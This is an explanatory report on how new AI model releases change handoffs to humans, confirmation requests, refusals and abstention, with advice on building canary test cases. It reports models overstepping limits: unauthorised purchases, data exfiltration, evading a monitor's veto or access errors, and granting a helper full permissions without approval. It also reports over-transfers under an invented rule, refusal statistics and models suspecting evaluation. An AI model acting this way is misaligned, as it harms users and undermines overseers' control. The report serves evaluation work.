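OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, differently, by putting it in simulated workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe way to finish. Graders counted unintended outcomes, such as a purchase that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the models' results with and without the default confirmation policy.

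| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

These figures can't extend the earlier series because they don't show whether an agent avoided an unauthorised purchase by asking first, finding a safer route or giving up. They do make the earlier scores look too high. Sol scored 98% on financial transactions in the July test, with a confirmation policy in place, but made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% on these tasks, which OpenAI had designed to make it fail.

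The effect of the upgrade depends heavily on the prompt. Sol's overall rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at two to three times, which matches the result with the policy, and contrasts it with the far larger gains on a cybersecurity test. A company that calls the model directly with a bare prompt would probably see a bigger change. Most of Sol's restraint over transactions came from the written policy, while Astra showed most of its restraint even without the policy.

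Two other tests look at what an agent does after it is blocked, which is often a good moment to go back to the user. In one, a second model vetoes a command. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the veto in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, the agent runs into an access error or a content restriction, and the share of runs in which it looked for a way round fell from 64% to 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained Astra on them.

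OpenAI later revised the tests slightly to add the smaller GPT-6 models, and Sol's score on the veto test rose from 5% to 7.3%. Comparing the 5% figure with a new model's score on the revised test would mix a change of model with a change of test. The gains also varied within the GPT-6 family. GPT-6 Sol, the natural replacement for GPT-5.6 Sol, improved only modestly on the test with access errors.

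The largest comparison used 54,218 real coding tasks from inside OpenAI. For each task, OpenAI had Sol and Astra each produce the next turn from the same earlier conversation, then used another model to flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags and Astra received 34. Both ran in OpenAI's production coding harness, but the card does not specify whether their system prompts were identical.

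Some of Astra's remaining failures came from not asking the user first. In one case, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra built one, gave it every available permission on the connected tools, turned off approval for individual actions, and started it without consulting the user.

Astra may not be as careful outside a test. In 9.6% of its coding comparison runs, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every task where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

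The UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. Counting every such question as a confirmation request would therefore overstate the model's caution.

### Questions about missing information

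A coding agent may also need facts that only a person has. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when such a fact is missing. The researchers took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could usually solve, and planted three to five gaps in each. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions.

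The agent has a tool called `ask_human`, but a fixed language model, Llama 3.3 70B, stands in for the human. It compares the agent's question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The agent then continues the task, so this is a clarifying question rather than a handoff.

Agents can find most gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the databases, and 11% when it could not. The researchers also checked that guessing would rarely help, and found that their reference models could solve no more than 5% of the tasks without the tool.

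The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of planted gaps that the agent's questions resolved) and precision (the share of its questions that targeted a gap).

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. Suppose an agent resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

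Trinh and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in the same harness with the same tools.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | |
| Recall | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Precision | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Ask-F1 | 22.3% | 32.1% |
| Solved, with the tool | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| Solved, with all facts supplied | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| **Software tasks** | | |
| Recall | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| Precision | 56.5% | 52.3% |
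| Ask-F1 | 33.2% | 35.6% |
| Solved, with the tool | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Solved, with all facts supplied | 67.3% | 67.3% |

On database tasks, the newer model found more of the gaps with almost no loss of precision. The two models did equally well when they had all the facts, so better questions, rather than greater database skill, probably explain the 18 extra tasks that GPT-5.4 solved with the tool. Most comparisons are less clear because a new model is often better at the work itself and so needs less help.

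The software result is much less persuasive. Recall rose by 3.5 points, precision fell by about four, and the number of solved tasks fell from three to two out of 150. An agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass, so a small gain in recall may not increase the number of tasks solved. The paper's text and its results table also differ by one to three points on the best models' success rates, and its failure analysis refers to "GPT 5.4 Pro" where the table lists GPT-5.4. Even on the database tasks, GPT-5.4 left more than three-quarters of the gaps unresolved.

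Ask-F1 alone isn't enough to decide an upgrade, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 33.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%, even though Claude found 34.6% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex found only 23.5%. Claude scored lower because it asked more irrelevant questions. A company for which a wrong assumption does as much harm as 20 unnecessary questions would reasonably prefer Claude.

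The researchers read the failures and found that the GPT models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A new model could therefore get better at recognising its own uncertainty without asking for help more often.

Training can considerably change how an agent asks for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Its precision, recall and share of tasks solved all improved on unseen tasks. Training on database tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. If that holds for larger models, changing a model's training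 for coding could also change how often it asks questions in a claims office.

### Transfers to support staff

The closest published match to the refund agent is *SupportAgentBench* (2026), from Adelante, a company that builds and runs customer-support agents for online shops. Adelante has a commercial interest in the subject, but its scoring rules are public. In the benchmark, 24 models each work the support desk of a travel-goods shop called Northline. A language model plays the customer for up to eight turns, and the agent can look up orders, send replacements, cancel, or transfer the conversation.

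The 162 cases comprise 120 that the agent should resolve, 24 that it must transfer and 18 that test whether it will do something forbidden, such as sending free goods to a customer who won't provide proof of damage. The leaderboard's "escalation" column is handoff recall, the share of the 24 that the agent transferred. "Over-escalation" is the share of the 120 that it transferred. Adelante counts a transfer only when the agent calls the handover tool. The judge model, GPT-5.5, is also one of the models being tested, but it doesn't determine whether a transfer took place.

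The next table converts the July 2026 percentages for four model families into approximate numbers of cases.

| Model | Required transfers made, of 24 | Needless transfers, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 (83%) | 10 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 (100%) | 10 (8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 (100%) | 6 (5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 (79%) | 18 (15%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 (88%) | 7 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21 (88%) | 12 (10%) |
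| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 (96%) | 14 (12%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23 (96%) | 12 (10%) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 21 (88%) | 11 (9%) |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each transferred roughly 30 of the 144 cases to a person, but GPT-5.2 missed four cases that needed one and GPT-5.5 missed none. Sonnet 5 transferred fewer cases overall than Sonnet 4.6, but more of those that needed a person.

These figures rest on very few cases. With only 24 required transfers, each case accounts for more than four percentage points, and the rise from 79% to 88% between the two Sonnet models is a difference of two cases. Which of these differences could be due to chance is covered in a later section. The GPT figures are medians of three runs, but both Sonnet figures come from a single run. The same case can go differently each time because the simulated customer improvises.

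The 24 cases fall into four kinds: abusive customers, suspicious changes of address, refunds outside the shop's policy, and requests the shop doesn't support. The published percentages fit six cases of each. Adelante's *sonnet-4.6 for customer support agents* reports that Sonnet 4.6 transferred every case of the first two kinds, two-thirds of the refund cases and half of the unsupported requests, which comes to 19. Sonnet 5 also transferred half of the unsupported requests and missed only three cases in all, so the two extra cases it transferred must have been refund cases.

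In those refund cases, the simulated customer says they bought the item eight months ago, used it and want their money back, but the test order was two days old. Sonnet 4.6 told the customer that the purchase was recent and pointed them to the ordinary returns process. Adelante calls this defensible but adds that the model handled identical claims inconsistently and that the shop's policy should determine the outcome. A better-designed order record might have removed the difference between the two models.

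Unsupported requests, such as one for gift wrapping and delivery to a hotel in Antarctica, raise a similar doubt. According to Adelante's *gpt-5.5 for customer support agents*, such requests account for about 86% of all missed transfers across the 24 models. GPT-5.2 transferred 44% of these requests and usually closed the others after politely explaining that the shop couldn't help. GPT-5.5 transferred 94% over three runs. Northline's policy sends such requests to a person, so each one that GPT-5.2 kept is a missed transfer. If a shop's policy let the agent say no, many of GPT-5.5's transfers would be needless, and the ranking of the two models might reverse.

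Missing a suspicious change of address is more worrying, because a thief could use one to divert somebody else's parcel. The older model was already good at transferring these requests to humans. Adelante's *gpt-5.2 for customer support agents* reports that GPT-5.2 transferred 94% of them over three runs. The one it did not transfer was a request to send an order to "a friend".

The needless transfers were also concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Sonnet 4.6 transferred two-thirds of the customers who wanted product recommendations, because the test shop's catalogue was empty and it refused to invent products. This was arguably good behaviour, given the flaw in the test. According to Adelante's *sonnet-5 For Customer Support Agents*, Sonnet 5 transferred routine problems simply because the item was expensive, although its instructions contained no such rule. Its low average of 6% could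 therefore rise considerably in a shop that sells expensive goods.

Forbidden actions did not become less frequent as transfers improved. In the 18 traps, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took three, four and three forbidden actions respectively, and the two Sonnet models took three and four. Adelante treats a difference of one or two as noise. Sonnet 4.6 also had trouble with confirmation requests. When customers wanted to cancel an order, it offered to do so and then cancelled it in the same message, before they could confirm.

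### More willing or less?

Providers say they want their models to ask fewer questions, at least about details. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 as a model that "asks for less guidance" than earlier ones. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a passage called `acting_vs_clarifying` to the system prompt of its Claude.ai chat service. The passage instructs the model to make a reasonable attempt when only minor details are missing, on the grounds that people usually want an attempt rather than questions. Companies that call Opus 4.7 directly don't get this passage, so anyone who judged the model only by the chat service could easily mistake the prompt's effect for a change in the weights.

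The case for telling a model to guess rather than ask is much stronger in a chat about holiday plans, where the user can correct a wrong guess in seconds, than for an agent that issues refunds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reported more overly agentic behaviour in computer use than in the previous model. Anthropic's findings on Sonnet 5 point the other way, though they concern the narrower setting of requests that might be harmful. It reports that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about these earlier in the conversation than previous models, for instance by asking what something is for before it starts work.

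The results don't show models becoming steadily more or less willing to involve a person. Confirmation scores stayed level, GPT-5.4 asked better questions about databases than GPT-5.3-Codex, and the newer GPT and Sonnet models chose more accurately which customers to transfer. But Gemini 3.5 Flash made more transfers of both kinds than Gemini 3 Flash, and Kimi K2.7 Code missed two required transfers that, judging by the totals, Kimi K2.6 might have made. Small samples could explain either difference. Among OpenAI's coding agents, GPT-5.6 overstepped users' intentions more than GPT-5.5 did, but eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra did so less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

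The most encouraging pattern is in the GPT and Sonnet support results, where the newer models handed over more of the cases that required a person while interrupting staff less. This is an improvement in judgement, because a general increase or decrease in caution wouldn't produce both changes. However, the results come from one simulated shop and depend heavily on whether a case about gift wrapping in Antarctica should go to a person.

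## How refusals, referrals and admissions of ignorance have changed between releases

Published tests of whether agents involve a human go back only to early 2025. Researchers have spent longer tracking related habits, such as declining a request, telling someone to see a professional, or admitting ignorance. Their results show how much a model's caution can change between releases. They are weaker evidence about handoffs, because none of these tests gave the model a human colleague who could take over the case.

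### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of the two models that then ran ChatGPT. They asked both versions the same 100 sensitive questions and checked by hand which replies gave a direct answer. They also repeated those questions with a jailbreak, a story that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, and asked both versions 1,506 multiple-choice opinion-poll questions.

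| Share of questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% | almost all | almost all |

The drop in GPT-4's answers to sensitive questions was probably what OpenAI wanted, since the models were not supposed to answer them. The drop on opinion polls is harder to defend. On one question, about the future importance of the United States in the world, GPT-4 picked an option in March but replied in June that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Over the same three months, GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing to answer sensitive questions, though the difference was only six questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but they could only observe the outputs.

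A steady handoff rate can hide considerable change, as GPT-3.5's steady response rate on the polls did. Its June version answered 27% of the questions differently from its March version. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers for March and 7.0% for June.

GPT-4 also refused more curtly. In March it might give a paragraph of reasons, but in June it often wrote a one-line apology. Those reasons may be a customer's only clue about where to go next.

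Changes in wording can also break software. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks despite an instruction to produce only code, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10%. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. Some harnesses might transfer a case to a human when the model's reply contains a certain phrase. If a new version words its replies differently, those transfers could stop even though the model is as willing to hand over cases as before.

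### Flat refusals in eight multimodal models

Newer models moved even further, mostly towards answering. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models that accept text and images, and later their successors, on the same 726 prompts. Professional red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) wrote the prompts to draw out illegal, unethical or false content. Annotators rated the harm in each reply and marked flat refusals, such as "I can't help with that", separately from harmless replies that engaged with the request.

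The table gives shares of the annotators' ratings, worked out from the study's counts because two of its printed refusal percentages contain errors.

| Model | Flat refusal | Harmless answer | Mildly harmful | Moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 76.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
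| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 30.2% | 7.8% | 30.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 26.1% | 7.0% | 26.9% |

GPT-5 almost never refused outright, and it seems to have replaced most of GPT-4o's refusals with harmless answers. The share of harmful ratings rose from 19% to 27%, but the whole increase was in the mildest category, and more serious harm became slightly less common. Claude also refused less, while both mild and more serious harm increased. Qwen refused more and produced less harm.

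In the study's counts, GPT-4o refused most in the first round and Qwen Omni in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest harmful ratings of the newer models, though it hardly ever refused. These results contradict the study's claim that Claude models refused most in both rounds and that this made them the safest.

Different annotators worked on the two rounds, so some of the change might come from how they interpreted "flat refusal". This can't explain much of the drop in GPT's flat refusals, because the second group applied the label to 40% of Qwen Omni's ratings and so clearly knew how to use it. The two Pixtral models differ in size and the two Qwen models in product type, so those comparisons are less like an ordinary upgrade.

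If GPT-5 declined the harmful part of a request and then offered some safe advice, annotators would have labelled the response a harmless answer, not a refusal. GPT-5 may therefore still withhold much of what GPT-4o withheld.

### Trust scores in open model lines

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, asked how well a model's score for one release predicts its score for the next. They gave three successive generations from each of four lines of open models 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points between neighbouring generations, while the researchers estimated that chance alone would have produced roughly 2.2. Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines.

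Some scores changed far more than the average. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, dropped from 51.3% to 24.7% between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Only one of the five tests, a variant of the XSTest benchmark, deals with refusal. It compares models' answers to yes-or-no questions about refusing with labels derived from the type of request.

| Model line | First generation | Second | Third |
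|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 51.6% | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Mistral | 73.5% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemma | 64.2% | 77.8% | 77.0% |

A higher score here means that a model has better judgement about refusals, as measured by those labels, not that it refuses more often. A model could also pass this test and then behave differently when it receives the actual request. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence about the much larger models behind most commercial agents. Still, the study gives a good reason not to assume that an old score applies to a new release just because the two share a family name.

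### Disclaimers and referrals in medical answers

Two medical studies appear to contradict each other, mostly because the teams counted different things. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that disclaimers had almost disappeared. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found that nearly every answer told the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted.

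| | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Statements that the model is not a qualified professional | Advice to consult a professional, now or if symptoms continue |
| "I suggest you consult your physician" | Does not count | Counts |
| Questions | 500 common searches about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results | 227 messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone |
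| Text models | 17, released from 2022 to 2025 | Four, all tested on 5 July 2025 |
| Main result | 26.3% of answers in 2022, 0.97% in 2025 | 97% of 908 answers |

If a model tells someone with chest pain to go to an emergency department immediately, Reis and colleagues would give the reply their highest rating, but Sharma and colleagues would record it as having no disclaimer because it doesn't mention the model's own limits.

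Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, but 89% of its answers in the tests by Reis and colleagues plainly told the patient to see a professional, in some cases urgently. Although the two studies used different questions, anyone who judged Grok 3 by its disclaimers would have greatly underestimated how often it refers people.

The questions matter because Reis and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom a referral was a natural reply. They dropped 773 of 1,000 messages, including those from people who already had a diagnosis or were in treatment. Sharma and colleagues included a question about whether two medicines interact, which gives a model less reason to suggest an appointment.

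The fall in disclaimers is real, but the headline figures come from an uneven set of models. The 2022 figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average of 7.5% covers nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a rate of 57.2%. Without it, the average would be about 1.3%. Comparisons within model families are more convincing. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 26.3% of answers, GPT-4 in 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo in 14.7% and GPT-4.5 in none. The rate also fell from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash and across three Claude models.

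The same researchers asked models, including successive versions of GPT-4o, to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August's and zero by November. The study's overall figure for images in 2025, 1.05%, looks like a mistake, because Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers on 68.8% of X-rays and about 26% of the other images, and averaging the four models from that year gives roughly 10%.

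Reis and colleagues did not compare releases, so their work doesn't show whether referrals have become more or less common. Unlike disclaimer counts, their data include a rating of how urgently each patient needed to be seen, which allows a rough equivalent of handoff recall. Of the 160 answers to urgent cases, 156 (97.5%) explicitly told the patient to see a professional. For low-urgency cases, where the raters thought online advice would do at first, at least 177 of 308 answers (57%) did the same. By this measure, the models referred nearly all the urgent cases, but also many patients who could probably have waited.

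GPT-4o rated the answers, although it was also one of the models tested, and its agreement with the two doctors who checked a sample ranged from moderate to substantial. More importantly, this kind of referral leaves all the work to the patient, so a clinic's agent that does nothing else has not handed the case to a human.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Many recent models have taken a test of abstention called AA-Omniscience. It has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the model has to write an answer and cannot choose from a list. The benchmarking firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

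$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer, not how often it is wrong overall. The table follows two model families.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Version of the test |
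|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | Original |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | Original |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | Original |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 1.1 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra also answered four percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not simply decline more of everything. The rate then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Part of that rise might come from version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy. The effect is probably small, since models mostly got those questions right and correct answers aren't counted in the rate.

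Google's models changed more. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point drop from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 4 Argon, a sister model of Gemini 4 Carbon, has since reached 4%. A model can guess heavily and still score well overall. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score of 40 models when the benchmark came out, because it knew so many of the answers.

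Rates can differ even between models with nearly identical names. An earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 0309 at 22% and Grok 4.20 0309 v2 at 17%.

Figures from different tests should not be combined into one trend. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 51% on AA-Omniscience. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI later changed its figure, and a spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. Comparing 92% from one test with 4.2% from the other would suggest a far bigger improvement than took place.

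If the harness passes abstentions on to staff, a change in this rate can greatly affect their workload. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol gets 550 of 1,000 questions right and GPT-6 Astra gets 590. At their measured rates, Sol would give 414 wrong answers and leave 36 questions unanswered or partly answered, while Astra would give 209 wrong answers and leave 201. Staff would receive more than five times as many questions from Astra, even though it answers more questions correctly.

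Admitting ignorance and involving a human are also separate skills. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't answer a question correctly, it guessed wrongly 92% of the time instead of admitting it didn't know. Yet it scored 98% on asking for confirmation of financial transactions in OpenAI's tests, where it had a written policy to follow.

### Fewer refusals can mean more handoffs or fewer

When a new model refuses less often, it responds in some other way to requests the old model would have refused. For example, a bank might block a customer's account after suspected fraud and require staff to review any request to unblock it. The old model often tells the customer "I can't help with that" and stops. A new model might transfer the customer to staff. Or it might explain why banks block accounts, list the documents the customer will need and suggest trying again tomorrow. That reply is polite, harmless and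 useful, but it doesn't send the request to staff for the required review.

The table gives invented figures for 100 such requests under the old model and two possible replacements.

| | Old model | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers the customer to staff | 50 | 85 | 45 |
| Refuses flatly | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives a partial answer and keeps the case | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Lifts the block itself | 5 | 5 | 5 |
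| Handoff recall | 50% | 85% | 45% |

Refusals fall from 40 to 5 with either replacement, so the bank can't tell from the refusal rate which one it has bought. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on unsupported requests in Adelante's support tests is a real example of the first pattern.

The second pattern would parallel what Ford and colleagues saw in GPT-5, where harmless answers replaced flat refusals. Training that rewards a safe partial answer over a refusal could produce this pattern. If the training examples include no way to reach a human, the model gets no practice choosing a transfer over a good partial answer. This explanation is a conjecture, since the researchers had no information about how the providers trained their models, and nobody appears to have measured refusals and transfers together across the same upgrade.

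A missed handoff of this second kind is harder to find than a refusal. Customers complain about refusals, and monitoring software can search for them, whereas a helpful partial answer looks like a success. The bank's harness can make matters worse if it automatically transfers every customer who gets a flat refusal. Under both the old model and Replacement A, 90 of the 100 requests would then reach staff. Under Replacement B, 50 would, although the model itself makes only five fewer transfers.

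Refusing a routine request can be better than transferring it. If a new model transfers an airline passenger who wants to add someone to a booking, when its predecessor would have refused, it refuses less often but hands off a case needlessly. More refusals can also do harm, if a new model is warier of anything resembling fraud and turns away customers whom its predecessor would have sent to a specialist.

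If an agent's refusal rate changes after an upgrade, the company needs to look at the conversations behind the change. The most useful are those about requests the old model refused, sorted by whether the new model handed the request to a human, partly answered it or carried it out.

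## Choosing and scoring the canary cases

Canary cases are fixed test cases with known right answers, in which the customer is simulated and no money moves. A company reruns them on each model version to compare how the models treat the same requests and detect changes in behaviour. They differ from a canary release, in which engineers send a small share of live traffic to a new model before they switch everyone over, exposing real customers to its mistakes.

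### Four groups of cases

| Group | Example for a refund agent | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Must-hand-over cases | A customer says a stranger has used their card | The agent passes if it hands the case over |
| Routine cases | A customer asks how to return an unopened kettle | The agent passes if it finishes the case itself |
| Boundary pairs | The same claim for 90 and for 110 euros, with a 100 euro limit | The agent passes if it gets both right |
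| Disputed cases | Two claims of 60 euros on one order | No pass or fail; the company tracks how often the agent hands over |

If the canary set had no routine cases, a model that transferred everybody would get full marks. But clear examples of either kind can be too easy. *How to Build an AI Support Agent* (Tech With RJ, 2026) contrasts a question about deleting a conversation with the message "My Visa card was stolen." An agent could sort those two by a few keywords. A boundary pair is harder to sort this way because its two cases read almost the same, and one fact changes the right answer.

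The example is disputed because the policy limits each refund to 100 euros but doesn't say whether two claims on one order count together toward that limit. Suppose the old model transfers the second claim to a human in two runs out of ten and the new model does so in nine. The company can't call the change better or worse, but it has learned that the models probably treat the limit differently.

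### Where the cases come from

Past incidents are the obvious first source of cases, including complaints, refunds that staff had to reverse and transfers that came too late. They show what real customers do, but they overrepresent the mistakes of whichever model was running at the time. To fill many of the gaps, someone goes through the written policy clause by clause and writes a pair of cases for each limit, exception and reserved decision, including situations that have never come up.

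Live cases add ordinary requests in customers' own words. The sample has to include cases the agent kept, because those include the missed handoffs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) picked user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, after software had removed identifying details, and kept each conversation up to that message. But a random sample contains few rare cases. If 1% of customers need a human, 300 sampled cases will include about three of them, so the company has to add more on purpose. Because of these additions, the handoff rate on the canary set does not predict the rate in live use.

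Each case also needs a trial run to check that its records make sense. The order dates in Adelante's refund cases, for example, contradicted the customers' stories.

### A boundary pair at the 100 euro limit

Suppose the agent can refund up to 100 euros and must hand larger refunds to staff. A customer's coffee grinder arrived yesterday with a cracked lid. The customer has attached a photo, has never had a refund before and wants the full price back. In one case the grinder cost 90 euros, so the agent should refund it, and in the other it cost 110 euros, so the agent should transfer the customer to staff.

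The price in the order record has to change along with the request. Otherwise a customer would be asking for 110 euros for a 90-euro grinder, which gives the agent another reason to involve staff. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) recommends that the two halves of a pair differ in exactly one fact that matters to the decision, and that the writer split any pair that differs in more than one.

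| 90 euro case | 110 euro case | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | Transfers | The agent applies the limit |
| Pays | Pays | It ignores the limit |
| Transfers | Transfers | It is too cautious about refunds |
| Transfers | Pays | It has misread the policy or the amounts |

Scoring the pair as a unit exposes an agent that pays no attention to the amount. If such an agent transfers cases at random with probability $h$, it transfers the 110 euro case with probability $h$ and keeps the 90 euro case with probability $1-h$. Its chance of passing the pair is

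$$h(1-h) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

An agent that always transfers gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs. *AgentAbstain* uses this kind of score for 263 pairs of tasks, in which a single change makes it wrong for the agent to go ahead. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have held back from. (A refusal or a clarifying question also counts as holding back, so these are not handoff figures.)

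*NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on transactions in digital collectibles, adds a check on the scoring rules. It runs the correct solution to each half of a pair on the other half, where that solution must fail. It also runs both solutions in sequence, in either order, and at least one half must still fail. For the refund agent, the combined solution would be to pay the money and also call the transfer tool. If the rule for the 90 euro case checks only for a payment and the rule for the 110 euro case checks only for a transfer, an agent that does both will pass both cases.

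The company then rewrites both halves in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, ideally changing one thing at a time. One version is angry, one is in Polish, and one mentions the amount halfway through a six-paragraph story. The angry customer must not demand a manager if the policy gives everyone a human on request. A Polish speaker should check the translation. If the agent transfers the angry 90 euro customer but pays the polite one, tone is affecting a decision that should depend on the amount.

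Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had another model write six wordings of each question and reviewed every one. The six count as a single question in the statistics, because a model tends to answer them alike. (How many separate cases a company needs is a matter for the next section.)

In other pairs, the deciding fact can appear only in the records. The half-flown trip can be paired with an unflown trip that the policy lets the agent cancel. In another useful pair, a customer says a supervisor has already approved a 110 euro refund, but only one of the two order records shows a matching approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, so a company that switches between them might well see a difference on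 that pair.

### Agreeing on the right answers

At least two people who know the policy should label each case without seeing each other's labels or any model's answer. They write down the label, the policy clause that supports it and the fact that decides the case. Kaplan accepts only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. If the answer depends on who is in charge, the setting has to establish who that is, and a user's claim is not enough.

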